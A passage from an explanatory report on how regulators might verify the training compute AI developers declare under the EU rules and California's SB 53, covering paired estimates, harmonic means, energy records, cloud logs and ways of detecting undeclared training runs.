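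Other objections would remain even if everyone knew the exact utilization. In distillation, a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one and can gain more ability per operation than from ordinary training. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* cites distillation as an example of computation that existing measures miss. The Commission's guidelines explicitly leave out the computation used to train the larger model.

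### Checking a declared figure

Erben and colleagues propose that providers submit two estimates, one from the hardware and one from the model's parameters and training tokens. Honest estimates can differ by up to a factor of two, so the researchers would treat only a difference of more than tenfold as evidence that a provider had broken the rules. Regulators could ask for more detail about smaller differences.

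They also suggest using the harmonic mean of the two estimates, which is closer to the lower one than the ordinary average is. For estimates of 7 × 10²⁴ and 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the harmonic mean is 9.3 × 10²⁴, just below the EU line, while the ordinary average is 1.05 × 10²⁵, just above it.

Agreement between the estimates is weak evidence if the provider supplies all the numbers. The developer of a model like Llama 3.1 405B could report its chip-hours truthfully but understate the number of training tokens and claim 9 percent utilization instead of 35. Both methods would then give slightly less than 10²⁵ FLOP. An unusually low utilization should make a regulator suspicious, but Beam's 13 percent shows that low figures can be genuine. The regulator would need records of training speed or chip activity to tell a genuine low figure from a false one.

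Energy records could provide a third estimate. *FLOP Around and Find Out* describes software that estimated training operations from power use and other external signals, with a median error of about 10 percent in a small experiment on two older GPUs. The author had first calibrated the software on similar workloads. A cluster of thousands of chips would be harder to assess because chips still draw a lot of power while waiting for data.

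Cloud companies could also help, because they already record how many chips a customer uses and for how long. Erben and colleagues note that these records give only an upper limit on the size of a training run. A developer could split its work among several cloud companies or own the data center. About 75 percent of data centers are outside Europe, so EU regulators would need other governments to cooperate or developers to volunteer the records.

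These checks help only if the regulator knows that a run took place. To find undeclared runs, the same study proposes that cloud companies identify their largest customers and that regulators keep a register of big clusters. Whistleblowers could report runs that developers conceal, and unexpectedly high benchmark scores could prompt an investigation. The most reliable method would be for chips to keep logs that inspectors can examine, but the technology for this does not yet exist.

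California's Department of Technology must recommend by January 1, 2027, whether to update SB 53's definitions. The law requires the department to consider whether people other than the developer can verify that a model is covered. A threshold based on chip-hours multiplied by peak speed would be easier to verify because it needs no utilization figure. However, it would count Beam's pretraining as 2.8 times as large as DeepSeek-V3's, even though both took about the same number of operations.
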